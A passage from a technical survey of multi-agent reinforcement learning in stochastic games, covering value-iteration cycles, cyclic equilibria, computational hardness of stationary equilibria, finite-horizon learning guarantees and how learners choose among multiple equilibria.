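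Friend-or-Foe Q avoids the cycle because its backups are non-expansive, but it converges to the wrong behaviour. If each player treats the other as a friend, both always send, and player 1 gets 0 when it could get 4 by keeping. If each treats the other as a foe, both always keep, and player 1 gets 4 from state 1 when it could get 9 by sending.

### Cyclic equilibria

Zinkevich and colleagues suggest using the cycle as the solution. A cyclic policy is a list of stationary policies that the players follow in order and then repeat. It is a cyclic equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating at any point in the cycle. The players need a shared clock to know which policy is current, and in the correlated version a mediator also recommends actions. A cyclic policy never reacts to what anyone has done, unlike tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last move.

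The policies have to run in the reverse of the order in which value iteration computed them. Round 9 chose the best actions on the assumption that the values from round 8 would follow, so the players must use the policy from round 9 first and the one from round 8 next. In the two-state game, the order of play is therefore:

| Clock | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | send |
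| 2 | send | send |
| 3 | send | keep |
| 4 | keep | keep |
| 5 | keep | keep |

Play soon settles into a five-step loop. Player 1 sends at clock 2, then player 2 keeps at clocks 3, 4 and 5 and sends at clock 1. Player 2 gives up its state at clock 1 because player 1 will send play straight back, earning player 2 another 3. Each loop earns player 1 a total of 9 and player 2 a total of 6, or 1.8 and 1.2 per step. At the stationary equilibrium, their long-run averages are only about 1.21 and 1.13.

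The benefit depends on the players' clocks agreeing. If player 2's clock runs one step ahead, player 2 sends one step too early, and player 1 keeps for a step before sending. The five-step totals then fall to 7 and 5. Two players from separate training runs could have learned the same cycle and still earn less together because they start it at different points.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that value iteration finds an exact cyclic equilibrium after finitely many rounds in NoSDE games, whatever the starting values, if the selector picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In other games the result is approximate. Their algorithm runs value iteration for T rounds, then finds the earlier round whose values are closest to the final ones. If that round is k rounds back and no value differs by more than ε, the algorithm returns the last k policies in reverse order.

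Each policy in this list is followed by the values for which value iteration computed it, except the last. After that one, play returns to the start of the list, where the values differ slightly from those assumed. This mismatch occurs once every k steps, so the error in any Q-value is at most

γε(1 + γ^k + γ^{2k} + …) = γε/(1 − γ^k).

Zinkevich and colleagues say a player can gain at most this much by deviating. However, a deviation replaces one action with another, and the errors in the two actions' Q-values can have opposite signs, so the limit should be twice as large. With k = 1, the doubled figure is the bound that Badger and colleagues prove for zero-sum games. The correction matters little in practice. For ε = 0.0001, γ = 3/4 and a cycle of five, a player can gain at most about 0.0002.

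In any game, value iteration must eventually produce values arbitrarily close to some it produced earlier, because the values stay within a bounded region. This argument does not require the selector to be continuous. It also gives no useful limit on the number of rounds or the length of the cycle, and Zinkevich and colleagues leave both questions open.

Cycling is also common outside value iteration. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) recounts that Shapley proved in 1964 that fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the others' past behaviour, does not always converge to a Nash equilibrium. Later researchers found cycles in many other games and learning rules, and Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proposed treating the stable outcomes of learning, including cycles, as the meaning of a game. A cyclic equilibrium is held to a stricter standard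 than a stable outcome, because no player may gain by deviating even if it knows the whole schedule.

### How often random games cycle

Zinkevich and colleagues also tested value iteration on random games, because a game designed to defeat an algorithm is little evidence of how often the algorithm fails. Rewards were whole numbers from 0 to 99, each joint action led to one randomly chosen next state, and the discount factor was 0.75. They ran value iteration for 1,000 rounds. They counted a run as converged to a stationary policy if no value changed by more than 0.0001 in the last round, and as converged to a cycle if the values repeated to the same accuracy with a period of at most 100.

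The first set consisted of 36,000 turn-taking games, 1,000 for each combination of 2 to 5 states and 2 to 10 actions. Of the games in which value iteration did not reach a stationary equilibrium, 52% had a deterministic stationary equilibrium that it missed. Failure to converge is therefore weak evidence that a game has no such equilibrium. Value iteration settled into a cycle of length 100 or less in 99.99% of the games.

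In the second set, both players chose at the same time in every state, with two or three actions each. Zinkevich and colleagues tried eight rules on these games: Friend, Foe, the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and five ways of choosing a correlated equilibrium. The rules succeeded less often as the number of states grew, because a larger game is more likely to contain a group of states on which the values cycle. In 26% of the games with 10 states and three actions, none of the eight rules found a stationary equilibrium, so trying several rules and keeping whichever one succeeds does not always work. Choosing the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff led to a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

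These percentages depend on how the games were generated. Games with random transitions, a different discount factor or more structured rewards could cycle more or less often. Still, the experiments show that cycling doesn't require a carefully constructed example.

### What the hardness results rule out

A better update rule might find a stationary equilibrium in every game, but probably not quickly. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) prove in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that finding even an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard with two players who take turns and a discount factor of 1/2. This means the problem is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general one-shot game.

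The theorem applies at some fixed tolerance if the limit on gains from deviating must hold from every starting state. If the limit has to hold only on average over starting states, Daskalakis and colleagues prove hardness for a tolerance that shrinks as the number of states grows. Extending this result to a fixed tolerance requires an unproved conjecture.

Looser equilibrium concepts don't avoid the problem. When players take turns, a mediator has no simultaneous actions to coordinate, so stationary coarse correlated equilibria are just as hard to find as stationary Nash equilibria. Coarse correlated equilibria are easy to compute in one-shot games. The difficulty comes from stationarity, which requires the same behaviour on every visit to a state. Without that requirement, an algorithm can efficiently compute an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium by working backwards from a distant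 last step.

The proof uses the feature that made the two-state game awkward, which is that player 2's rewards forced player 1 to send with a particular probability. That probability was 2/3, and changing two of the rewards made it 1/2. Daskalakis and colleagues treat such probabilities as the values in a circuit. They build small groups of states that act as gates, with rewards that force one equilibrium probability to depend on others in a chosen way. Finding the equilibrium then means finding consistent values for the whole circuit, which is a known PPAD-hard problem. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) gives a simpler proof of hardness for games in which players take turns.

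Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so adding states and an infinite future does not move the problem into a harder class than one-shot Nash equilibrium. They define a map on joint policies that gives more probability to any action that would raise its player's value. The fixed points of this map are exactly the stationary equilibria. Unlike the equilibrium backup, the map is continuous, which guarantees that a fixed point exists, but applying the map repeatedly need not converge to one.

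These results narrow the options for repairing value iteration. In a turn-taking game, a round of backups takes little computation because it only involves taking maxima. Unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm, any rule whose rounds are similarly fast must, in some games, either fail or need an enormous number of rounds. The same applies to learning from samples, since a computer could simulate the game and run the learner on it. Methods for restricted classes of games remain possible. For example, *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) shows how to find stationary equilibria in polynomial time in turn-taking games whose rewards have additional structure.

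Value iteration fails even on the two-state game, which can be solved with a few lines of algebra, so hardness does not explain the cycle itself.

### Learning policies alongside values

A method that reaches the probabilities 2/3 and 5/12 has to search for policies as well as Q-values. One established approach, the homotopy method, starts with separate single-player problems and tracks the solution as it gradually deforms them into the actual game. Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*, note that homotopy methods provably reach stationary equilibria. However, these methods need the transition probabilities in advance, and the work per iteration grows exponentially with the number of players.

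Prasad and colleagues propose an alternative that learns from samples and needs less computation. They treat values and policies as unknowns in a single optimisation problem. They minimise the total gap between the value assigned to each player and that player's expected return, under the constraint that no action is worth more than the assigned value. The gap is zero exactly at a stationary Nash equilibrium. Their actor-critic method runs on two timescales, with the critic quickly estimating the values of the current policy and the actor slowly changing the policy. Each player must observe everyone's rewards. Prasad and colleagues state that the method converges to a stationary equilibrium in any discounted general-sum game in which every policy keeps returning to every state.

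That claim is too strong. The actor makes an action more likely if the players' combined return from it is higher than expected, and the player's own return affects only the speed of the change. For example, in one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Cooperating adds 2 to the combined payoff whatever the other player does. The method therefore drives both players towards cooperation, although each could gain 1 per step by defecting. The game has only one state, so it meets the condition about returning to every state. The error in the proof is the assumption that an action which benefits the player who takes it must also raise the combined return.

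In the two-state game, the combined reward is highest if player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, so the actor's updates move towards that joint policy. However, player 2 could gain 1.14 by deviating from it.

The experiments do not expose this flaw. The largest has 810,000 states and involves two players who try to stay close together on a grid. Prasad and colleagues call it a general-sum game, but both players receive the same reward. The method brought the players into a 4-by-4 area, compared with 8-by-8 for Nash-Q, and took about 42 minutes for 50 million updates, while Nash-Q took nearly 50 hours. This is good evidence of speed in a common-payoff game but little evidence about games with conflicting interests. An earlier actor-critic method, which Vivek Borkar published in 2002, also has a convergence proof, but *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) points out that the proof concerns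 a weaker notion than Nash equilibrium.

Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2020), in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, tested a different approach on the two-state game. A no-regret algorithm adjusts its action probabilities so that, in the long run, its average reward is at least as good as that of the best single action in hindsight. The authors run a copy of such an algorithm in every state, with the current Q-values as its rewards. They then update the Q-values with the expected value under the current policy rather than a maximum or an equilibrium payoff. Because each copy stores information about past rewards, the policy contains information that the current Q-values lack.

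Zinkevich and colleagues tested six algorithms. In all six runs, the average Q-values approached the correct ones and player 1's average probability of sending converged. However, it converged to the correct value of 2/3 for only two of the algorithms, and the current policies of the other four kept cycling. The theorem of Zinkevich and colleagues allows this result, in which an algorithm learns the right Q-values but not the right policy.

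One of the two successful algorithms was optimistic multiplicative weights, which gives extra weight to the most recent reward. The standard version counts that reward twice, and its current policy did not converge in this game, but counting the reward three or more times worked. The other was a new rule, regret matching++, which chooses actions in proportion to their accumulated regrets and ignores any negative regret from a single round. Kash and colleagues offer a proof that it is a no-regret algorithm, but a simple example contradicts this, so its success in the two-state game must have some other explanation. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 on a random third of rounds, the other gives 1 on the remaining rounds, and each gives 0 otherwise. The rule eventually chooses the better action only about 59% of the time and averages 0.53 per round, while always choosing that action would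 average 0.67.

Both algorithms also converged in 100 further runs each, in which the learner updated only the states visited during play. But the evidence comes from a single NoSDE game, and Kash and colleagues have not proved convergence for Markov games. Training is also centralised, since each player needs the other's current policy.

Two findings give reason to doubt that the result extends to every game. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* cites a 2003 theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that uncoupled learning rules, in which a player's updates do not depend on the other players' payoffs, cannot guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in general classes of games. Some learners that observe only their own payoffs reach stationary equilibria in broad classes of games, but those equilibria are deterministic, and a NoSDE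 game has no deterministic stationary equilibrium.

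## What finite-horizon methods guarantee

Value iteration cycles on the two-state game because no single round's policy is good enough to use forever. If play ends after a known number of steps, the same backups produce an exact equilibrium, whichever equilibrium selector the algorithm uses. A learner that must estimate the game from data can still guarantee low exploitability, although two training runs may return different policies with different payoffs.

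### Working backwards from the last step

The finite-horizon algorithm of Kearns and colleagues starts at the end of the game. With one step left, each state's stage game is its reward table, and the selector picks a Nash equilibrium of that table. With two steps left, each table entry is the immediate reward plus the expected payoff from the equilibria just selected. The algorithm continues back to the first step and returns a separate policy for each number of steps remaining.

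A short induction proves that this is an equilibrium of the whole game. Assume that the policies for the last t steps form an equilibrium from every state. With t + 1 steps left, each entry in a stage game is exactly what a player will receive if the players choose that joint action now and follow those policies afterwards. No player can gain by deviating later, by assumption, or by deviating now, because the selected strategies are a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

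The proof never compares the equilibria of two different stage games, so it holds even if the selector picks very different equilibria for similar games. A contraction is necessary only when repeated backups have to converge to a single set of values. Here the algorithm computes the values for each number of remaining steps once and never revises them.

In a nine-step version of the two-state game, again with a discount factor of 3/4, the players use the choices from round 9 of value iteration first, then those from round 8, and so on down to round 1. These choices form an exact equilibrium, but they depend heavily on the length of the game. In state 1, player 1 keeps if nine steps remain and sends if eight remain. Starting there, its expected total is 5.60 in the nine-step game and 6.14 in the eight-step game, so the extra step makes player 1 worse off even though no reward is negative.

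Computing time grows with the square of the number of states and exponentially with the number of players. Changing the selector changes which equilibrium the algorithm finds. Each state may have several equilibria to choose from, so the whole game can have exponentially many.

If a solver's stage-game solutions leave each player up to η to gain by deviating, a player can gain at most η at each step, and so at most ηH over a game of H steps. Golowich (2023) proves this for coarse correlated equilibria in *Computation and Learning of Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, and the same argument works for Nash equilibria. The errors add up instead of multiplying because the algorithm backs up the payoffs that its chosen policy will produce, even if that policy is slightly exploitable.

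Backward induction also gives a near-equilibrium of an endless discounted game. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, all rewards after the first 66 steps are worth less than 0.01 in total. The players can therefore follow a 66-step equilibrium and then act arbitrarily, and no player can gain more than 0.01 by deviating. This policy is not stationary because it depends on the step number, and finding a stationary equilibrium remains computationally hard.

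### Solving an estimated game

A learner usually has only an estimate of the game. Let V_i(π) be player i's true expected total under joint policy π, and let V̂_i(π) be the expected total in the estimated game. Suppose the two differ by at most ε for every player and every joint policy.

Let π̂ be an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, and let π′ be the joint policy that results if player i alone deviates from it. Then

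V_i(π′) ≤ V̂_i(π′) + ε ≤ V̂_i(π̂) + ε ≤ V_i(π̂) + 2ε.

The first and last inequalities hold because the estimates are accurate to within ε. The middle one holds because π̂ is an equilibrium of the estimated game. Player i can therefore gain at most 2ε by deviating in the true game. This is the one-shot bound of Areyan Viqueira and colleagues, with whole policies in place of single actions.

The argument applies to every equilibrium of the estimated game, so it needs no assumption about the selector. It also doesn't require π̂ to be close to an exact equilibrium of the true game. The bound can't be improved in general, because even a player choosing alone between two actions can lose almost 2ε if the better action's value is underestimated by ε and the other's is overestimated by ε.

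Accurate estimates of single-step rewards and transitions are enough to satisfy the assumption for every joint policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, every estimated reward is within ρ of its true value, and the estimated probability of any set of next states is within d of its true value. Reward errors then contribute at most Hρ to the error in a policy's value. A transition error at step h affects at most H − h later rewards, so transition errors contribute at most dH(H − 1)/2. With ten steps and ρ = d = 0.001, each policy's estimated value is within 0.055 of its true value. An exact equilibrium of the estimated game therefore has an exploitability of at most 0.11 in the true game, where a player can earn up to 10.

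Kearns and colleagues also give a method for games with too many states to list, if a simulator is available. From the current state, the method samples m next states for each joint action, does the same from each of those, and continues to the end of the game. It then solves the sampled stage games from the last step to the first. The time per decision does not depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps. If m grows roughly as T³/ε², where T is the number of steps, the exploitability is at most 2Tε.

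### Two accurate runs with different results

The 2ε bound limits what a player can gain by deviating, but not how much payoffs can differ between equilibria. For example, in the earlier matching game, both players get nothing unless they choose the same action. If both play A, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both play B, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. In an extended version, player 1 first decides whether to enter this game or stay out. If player 1 stays out, player 1 gets 1.5 and player 2 gets nothing. All payoffs are undiscounted totals.

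Two training runs use the same selector, which picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Every estimate is correct except player 2's payoff when both players play B, which is 0.01 too high in one run and 0.01 too low in the other.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated payoff to player 2 if both play B | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Equilibrium selected after entry | Both play A | Both play B |
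| Player 1's opening choice | Enter | Stay out |
| True payoffs (player 1, player 2) | 2, 1 | 1.5, 0 |
| True exploitability | 0 | 0 |

The bound allows an exploitability of up to 0.02, and both runs are below that. However, the players never meet in the second run, and both earn less than in the first. More data may not help, because an error of 0.0001 would have the same effect.

A selector that always chose A would make the two runs agree here, but in the parking game every selector can produce this kind of disagreement when robot 1 is almost indifferent between the bays.

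### Exploring enough to trust the estimate

The remaining problem is collecting the right data. Golowich uses a combination lock to show why random actions are not enough. At each step, one of two actions moves the player forward, and the other ends any chance of a reward. In a 40-step lock, random play reaches the halfway point about once in a million attempts, so the learner has almost no data about the second half.

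Exploration bonuses solve this by making unfamiliar actions look better than the data alone suggest. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, build them into an algorithm called optimistic Nash value iteration. The version for general-sum games keeps an upper and a lower estimate of every Q-value. In each episode, which is one complete play of the game, it does the following:

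1. Working backwards from the last step, it adds a bonus to each upper estimate and subtracts the same bonus from each lower one. After t visits to a state and joint action, the bonus is proportional to H√(S/t), where S is the number of states.
2. At each state, it selects an equilibrium of the upper estimates and computes that equilibrium's payoffs under both the upper and the lower estimates.
3. The players follow the resulting joint policy for one episode, and the algorithm adds the new data to its model.

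In each episode, the algorithm computes the gap between each player's upper and lower values at the starting state and takes the largest. At the end, it returns the policy from the episode where this largest gap was smallest.

The gap between the selected policy's upper and lower values is an upper limit on its exploitability if the bonuses are large enough to cover the estimation errors, which they are with high probability. The policy is an equilibrium of the upper estimates, so no deviation has a higher upper value. The true payoff from deviating is therefore at most the policy's upper value, while the true payoff from following the policy is at least its lower value. Both values describe the same joint policy, so the limit holds even if the selector picks a different equilibrium in the next episode.

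The gap is at most twice the expected sum of the bonuses along the policy's path under the estimated model. Each visit reduces a bonus, and over K episodes the sum of all the bonuses grows only as √K. The average gap therefore shrinks as 1/√K, and the smallest gap is no larger than the average. Liu and colleagues prove that the returned policy has an exploitability of at most ε after about

H⁴S²(A₁ × A₂ × … × A_m)/ε²

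episodes, where A_i is player i's number of actions and the formula omits constants and logarithmic factors. With ten steps, 100 states, two players with five actions each and ε = 0.5, this comes to 10 billion episodes. With six such players, it is 625 times as many.

These are worst-case figures. For small ε, the two-player zero-sum version needs only about H³SA₁A₂/ε² episodes, 1,000 times fewer in a game with ten steps and 100 states. Liu and colleagues save one factor of S by adding a second bonus based on the gap at the next step, which lets the main bonus be much smaller. A sharper estimate of the sampling noise saves a factor of H.

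In another version, the learner explores before it knows the rewards. It repeatedly chooses joint actions that lead to the least familiar parts of the game, then solves the estimated game by ordinary backward induction. The number of episodes follows the same general-sum formula, and preparing for N reward functions adds only a factor of about log N. The estimated game may have several Nash equilibria, and Liu and colleagues prove that each is an ε-approximate equilibrium of the true game.

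### Replacing the table with features

*Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation* extends this approach to games with too many states for a table. It assumes the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features of the state and joint action. The algorithm, NQOVI, estimates the weights on these features by regression. It adds a larger bonus to combinations of features that are rare in its data, and selects Nash equilibria of the resulting stage games.

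The paper measures performance by regret, which here means the sum of the exploitabilities of the policies used in each episode. Its stated bound after K episodes is about √(Kd³H⁵), so the average exploitability falls to ε after about d³H⁵/ε² episodes. The corresponding single-player algorithm needs d³H⁴/ε², which is fewer by a factor of H. Neither figure contains the number of states. However, a game with no structure needs a separate feature for every state and joint action, which makes the bound worse than that of Liu and colleagues.

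The latest policy can be bad even when average exploitability is low. An average of 0.01 is compatible with an exploitability of 1 in every hundredth episode. NQOVI keeps no lower estimates, so it cannot use the gap between upper and lower estimates to identify a good episode. A user can instead pick one episode's joint policy at random, and its expected exploitability will equal the average. Averaging each player's action probabilities across episodes can produce a policy that is not an equilibrium, even if every episode's policy is one. Suppose that half the episodes of the matching game use "both play A" and half use "both play B", which are both exact equilibria. After averaging, each player independently plays A half the time and earns 0.75, but player 1 could earn 1 by always playing A.

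The proof of the regret bound also has a gap. NQOVI fits its weights to data that have already influenced its value estimates, so the regression must be accurate for every value function the algorithm might produce. The proof approximates these functions with a finite set of representatives. But the lemma that counts the representatives treats the other players' policies as fixed, whereas in the algorithm those policies change with the value estimates.

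In the parking game, suppose the state includes a position x between 0 and 1, and robot 1's estimated advantage from bay A is x − w, where w is an estimated weight. Ignoring the bonuses, robot 1 chooses bay B when x is below w, so robot 2's value is 1 when x is below w and 0 when x is above it. Any two different values of w therefore give value functions that differ by 1 at some position. There are infinitely many such functions, so any finite set of representatives leaves some of them at least ½ away from every representative. The regret bound may still be true, but this argument does not establish it.

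Gonzales and colleagues criticise NQOVI because small errors in the estimated payoffs can make its selected equilibrium jump, and they propose a smoothed, risk-averse alternative. As the 2ε argument shows, such a jump need not increase exploitability, but it is a problem here because the proof depends on similar weights giving similar values. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in their general-sum algorithm with a bonus large enough to cover every possible value function at once, which increases the number of episodes required by a factor of S.

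### Nash-Q with a fixed selector

Ordinary Nash-Q updates one table entry at a time instead of recomputing all its values in each episode. For finite-horizon games, the convergence theorem in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* covers values, policies and exploitability. The equilibrium selector must be a fixed rule that depends only on the state, including the time, and the stage game, which excludes a solver that keeps its previous answer for as long as possible.

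Backward induction with the true transition probabilities and this selector determines the Q-values that are the theorem's target. Under the usual sampling conditions, which quantities converge depends on how the selector behaves near the target stage games.

| What converges | What must be continuous at each target stage game |
|---|---|
| Q-values and expected payoffs, to those of the target | The selected payoffs |
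| Exploitability, to zero | The selected payoffs |
| Action probabilities, to those of the target | The selected strategies |

The selected payoffs are continuous if the selected strategies are, or if all equilibria of the target stage game give the same payoffs. In the second case, the learner's values converge and its exploitability goes to zero, but its policy may not converge because it can keep switching between equally good equilibria.

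The game and the selector determine the target, so two runs that meet the condition on payoffs converge to the same values. If they also meet the condition on strategies, they converge to the same policy. This is a stronger guarantee of repeatability than the 2ε bound, but a user can't check either condition without knowing something about the target games. The theorem also doesn't give the number of episodes needed for an accurate result.

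The totals in the two-run example are exactly tied, so it fails the condition on payoffs, and Nash-Q's exploitability can stay high as a result. Noise can keep switching the selector between A and B throughout training. If the selector has picked A in 60% of the updates, and the learning rates weight all updates equally, entering the game is estimated to be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 to player 1, who therefore enters instead of taking 1.5. But if the selector currently picks B, entering is worth only 1, so player 1 could gain 0.5 by staying out. An algorithm that recomputes every value backwards from its current model avoids this, because its opening choice and its later equilibrium come from the same estimates.

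The paper's experiments do not test the difficult cases. Nash-Q finished on only one of eight tasks, a repeated stag hunt, and timed out after 96 hours on the others. In the stag hunt, both players received the same reward for establishing lasting cooperation, so it was a common-payoff game, in which choosing the best equilibrium already gives continuous values.

### The solver and the shared run

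The bounds for Nash equilibria apply to the number of episodes, not computing time. They assume that a solver returns an exact Nash equilibrium of every stage game, even though computing one is PPAD-hard. Liu and colleagues can instead use correlated or coarse correlated equilibria, which are easier to compute, but the guarantee then covers only the type of equilibrium used, and the players need a shared random signal to follow the policy.

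In two-player zero-sum games, the players do not need the signal. Liu and colleagues compute a coarse correlated equilibrium at each stage and return only each player's own action probabilities. This works because a player who deviates in advance faces only the other player's separate probabilities, which in a zero-sum game limit the deviator's reward.

Golowich also describes V-learning, in which each player learns from its own actions and rewards without observing the others' actions. In two-player zero-sum games, it finds an approximate Nash equilibrium. In general-sum games, it finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, and the players need shared random bits to play it even though they trained independently.

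The Nash guarantees also assume that all players take their policies from the same run. NQOVI is a central solver with access to every player's Q-values. The paper suggests that players could instead estimate one another's Q-values from observed rewards, but does not analyse that version. Kearns and colleagues warn that even two copies of the same sampling algorithm may not be safe to combine, because small differences in the samples can lead to different equilibria. In the earlier example, if player 1 uses its policy from the first run and player 2 uses its policy from the second, player 1 enters and plays A, player 2 plays B, and both earn nothing.

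## How learners choose among several equilibria

If each player has its own learner and solves the stage games separately, the players can end up with strategies from different equilibria, even within a single training run.

### When each learner solves the stage game alone

The two robots with self-favouring selectors collide at the doorway even though both solvers work correctly. A Nash strategy is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the same equilibrium, but it may be a terrible reply to their strategies in a different one.

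More experience does not correct the error. Robot 1's table can have the right payoff for every joint action at the doorway, including 0 for a collision. But the update for the corridor uses 10, the payoff of the equilibrium that robot 1 selected, whatever the robots do next. The estimate for approaching therefore settles at 8.20, while approaching yields 1 on average.

Single-player Q-learning also updates toward the value of the best next action, even when the learner explores a different one. This does no harm, because the learner can take the best action once it stops exploring. In a Markov game, however, no player can carry out the selected joint action alone.

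The risk that players choose different equilibria grows quickly with the number of choices. If play passes through ten states with two equilibria each, and two players choose independently at random, they match in every state only once in 1,024 attempts on average. Three players all match about once in a million attempts.

### Hu and Wellman's grid games

Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q on two games that differ in how many sets of equilibrium Q-values they have. In both, two robots start in the bottom corners of a three-by-three grid. A robot earns 100 for reaching its goal and loses 1 if both robots try to enter the same cell.

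In the first game, each robot's goal is the opposite top corner. The shortest route takes four moves, two sideways and two up, so each robot has six such routes and there are 36 pairs. In 26 pairs, the robots try to enter the same cell at the same time. The other ten are the equilibria that Burkov and Chaib-draa, in *Distributed Planning in Stochastic Games with Communication*, list for a four-move version of the game. All ten bring both robots to their goals equally fast, so they have the same values. Hu and Wellman report one equilibrium Q-function for this game, and Nash-Q consistently converged.

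Even with a single set of Q-values, the robots have to agree on a pair of routes. If each robot picked one of the ten equilibria at random and followed its own route from that equilibrium, they would collide 46% of the time.

In the second game, the robots share a goal in the middle of the top row. A robot can step into the bottom middle cell and go straight up, or it can go up from its corner, where a barrier stops it half the time. The run ends when either robot reaches the goal, and both score if they arrive together. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot that takes the middle route earns about 98. The other has a 50% chance of arriving in time, so it earns about 49 on average. The game has three equilibria: robot 1 takes the middle, robot 2 takes it, or each tries for it about 97% of the time and earns about 49. Hu and Wellman report Q-functions for these three equilibria. Learning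 sometimes failed to converge in this game.

An early choice in this game can reinforce itself. Suppose robot 1's tables give the starting position a value of 98 for robot 1 and 49 for robot 2. A collision sends both robots back to the start, so robot 1 values a collision at −1 + 0.99 × 98, or about 96. Heading for the middle then looks better to robot 1 whatever robot 2 does, and the stage game has only one equilibrium. If robot 2's tables have these two values swapped, heading for the middle also looks better to robot 2 whatever robot 1 does, and its stage game has only one equilibrium too. Both robots then head for the middle and collide on every attempt, losing 1 each time, and neither set of tables changes.

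A shared selection rule prevents players from choosing different equilibria. In the Nash-Q experiments, learners could take the first equilibrium that the solver found, the second, or the best. Burkov and Chaib-draa object that "first" and "second" only work if all the players compute the same equilibria in the same order. Players therefore cannot use different solvers, or fast randomised ones that may return different equilibria on each run.

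In Hu and Wellman's experiments, the trained robots followed a joint optimal path more often with Nash-Q than with single-agent Q-learning, in which each robot ignores the other's actions. Both robots also did better when even one of them used Nash-Q. These results are evidence for learning about joint actions, but players whose rules for selecting an equilibrium were designed separately might not do as well.

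### The four selectors of correlated-Q learning

Correlated-Q learning, which Amy Greenwald and colleagues proposed in 2002, backs up the payoffs of a correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. It also makes the selector an explicit part of the algorithm. Let σ(a) be the probability that the mediator recommends joint action a, and let

U_i(σ) = Σ σ(a) Q_i(s,a)

be player i's expected payoff. The four selectors choose from the correlated equilibria of the stage game as follows.

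| Selector | What it maximises | Result at the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Σ_i U_i(σ), the sum of payoffs | Total of 16, however often each robot goes first |
| Egalitarian | min_i U_i(σ), the lowest payoff | A fair coin, with 8 for each robot |
| Republican | max_i U_i(σ), the highest payoff | One robot always goes first and gets 10 |
| Libertarian | U_i(σ_i), with a separate σ_i for each player | Both go and both get 0 |

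Under the libertarian rule, each player finds its favourite equilibrium σ_i and plays its own part of it, so the resulting joint strategy may not be an equilibrium. At the doorway, the two robots behave exactly like the earlier pair with self-favouring selectors.

The other three rules return a single distribution, but they can have ties. The utilitarian rule ranks all ways of sharing the doorway equally, and the republican rule doesn't specify which robot gets 10. Two solvers could therefore follow the same rule and return different distributions.

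A solver can apply the utilitarian and egalitarian rules with one linear program each. The egalitarian program maximises a number t subject to t ≤ U_i(σ) for every player i. The republican and libertarian rules need one linear program per player.

In a two-player zero-sum game, every correlated equilibrium has the same payoffs, so the choice of rule doesn't affect the values. In a common-payoff game, the first three rules all maximise the shared payoff. The libertarian rule does too if only one joint action is best, but if several tie for best, the players may choose different ones.

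Shoham and colleagues report that correlated-Q learning, which had no convergence proof, converged in several simulations to equilibria that needed no correlation. In those cases, the players could act without a mediator after training. Zinkevich and colleagues later tested random games and showed that convergence is not guaranteed.

When the selected equilibrium involves correlation, the mediator must be present during play as well as training. With the egalitarian rule, for example, the corridor value falls from 6.76 to 4.60 if the robots have to randomize independently. Shoham and colleagues see no reason to expect players to have access to the signal that a computed equilibrium requires.

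### Learning to agree in common-payoff games

When all players receive the same payoff, they have no conflict over which equilibrium to choose, so a designer can impose a convention, such as always using the first optimal joint action in alphabetical order. Wang and Sandholm, in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, point out that such conventions can fail when players learn from independently noisy rewards. Joint actions that are exactly tied will almost never look tied in the estimates, so each player picks whichever looks better to it instead of using alphabetical order to break the tie.

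Wang and Sandholm also give a game in which learners can settle on a suboptimal equilibrium. Three players each choose 1, 2 or 3. Everyone gets 10 if all three choices match, 5 if all three differ, and −20 otherwise. The three matching outcomes are optimal equilibria. The six outcomes in which all choices differ are also equilibria, because any player who switches alone lowers the payoff from 5 to −20. Learners that best-respond to one another's past actions can get stuck in one of these six.

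The optimal adaptive learning algorithm removes this trap by replacing each stage game with a virtual game, which gives a reward of 1 for every optimal joint action and 0 for any other. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 choose actions 1, 2 and 3 respectively. In the virtual game, player 3 gets 0 whatever it does, so it may switch to action 1 at random. Player 2's only best reply is then action 1, because both other players choose it.

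The players settle on one of the optimal joint actions through adaptive play, a rule H. Peyton Young introduced in 1993. Each player remembers the last m joint actions taken in the current state, draws k of them at random, and best-responds to how often the others took each action in that sample. The memory must be long enough for the players to draw samples that lead them out of a mismatch, so the theorem requires m ≥ k(L + 2), where L is the largest number of single-player best responses needed to reach agreement. In the three-player game L is 2, so players who sample two past joint actions need to remember at least eight.

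Choosing randomly between equally good actions helps players escape a mismatch, but it can also disrupt an agreement. Suppose two players each choose A or B and get 1 unless both choose B, in which case they get 0. If both are choosing A, either can switch to B alone and still get 1, but if both switch at once they get 0. Wang and Sandholm therefore add a bias. When a player's sample contains an optimal joint action, and the others' actions throughout the sample are consistent with one, the player repeats its own part of the most recent optimal joint action. This bias keeps the players at an optimal joint action once they have settled on it.

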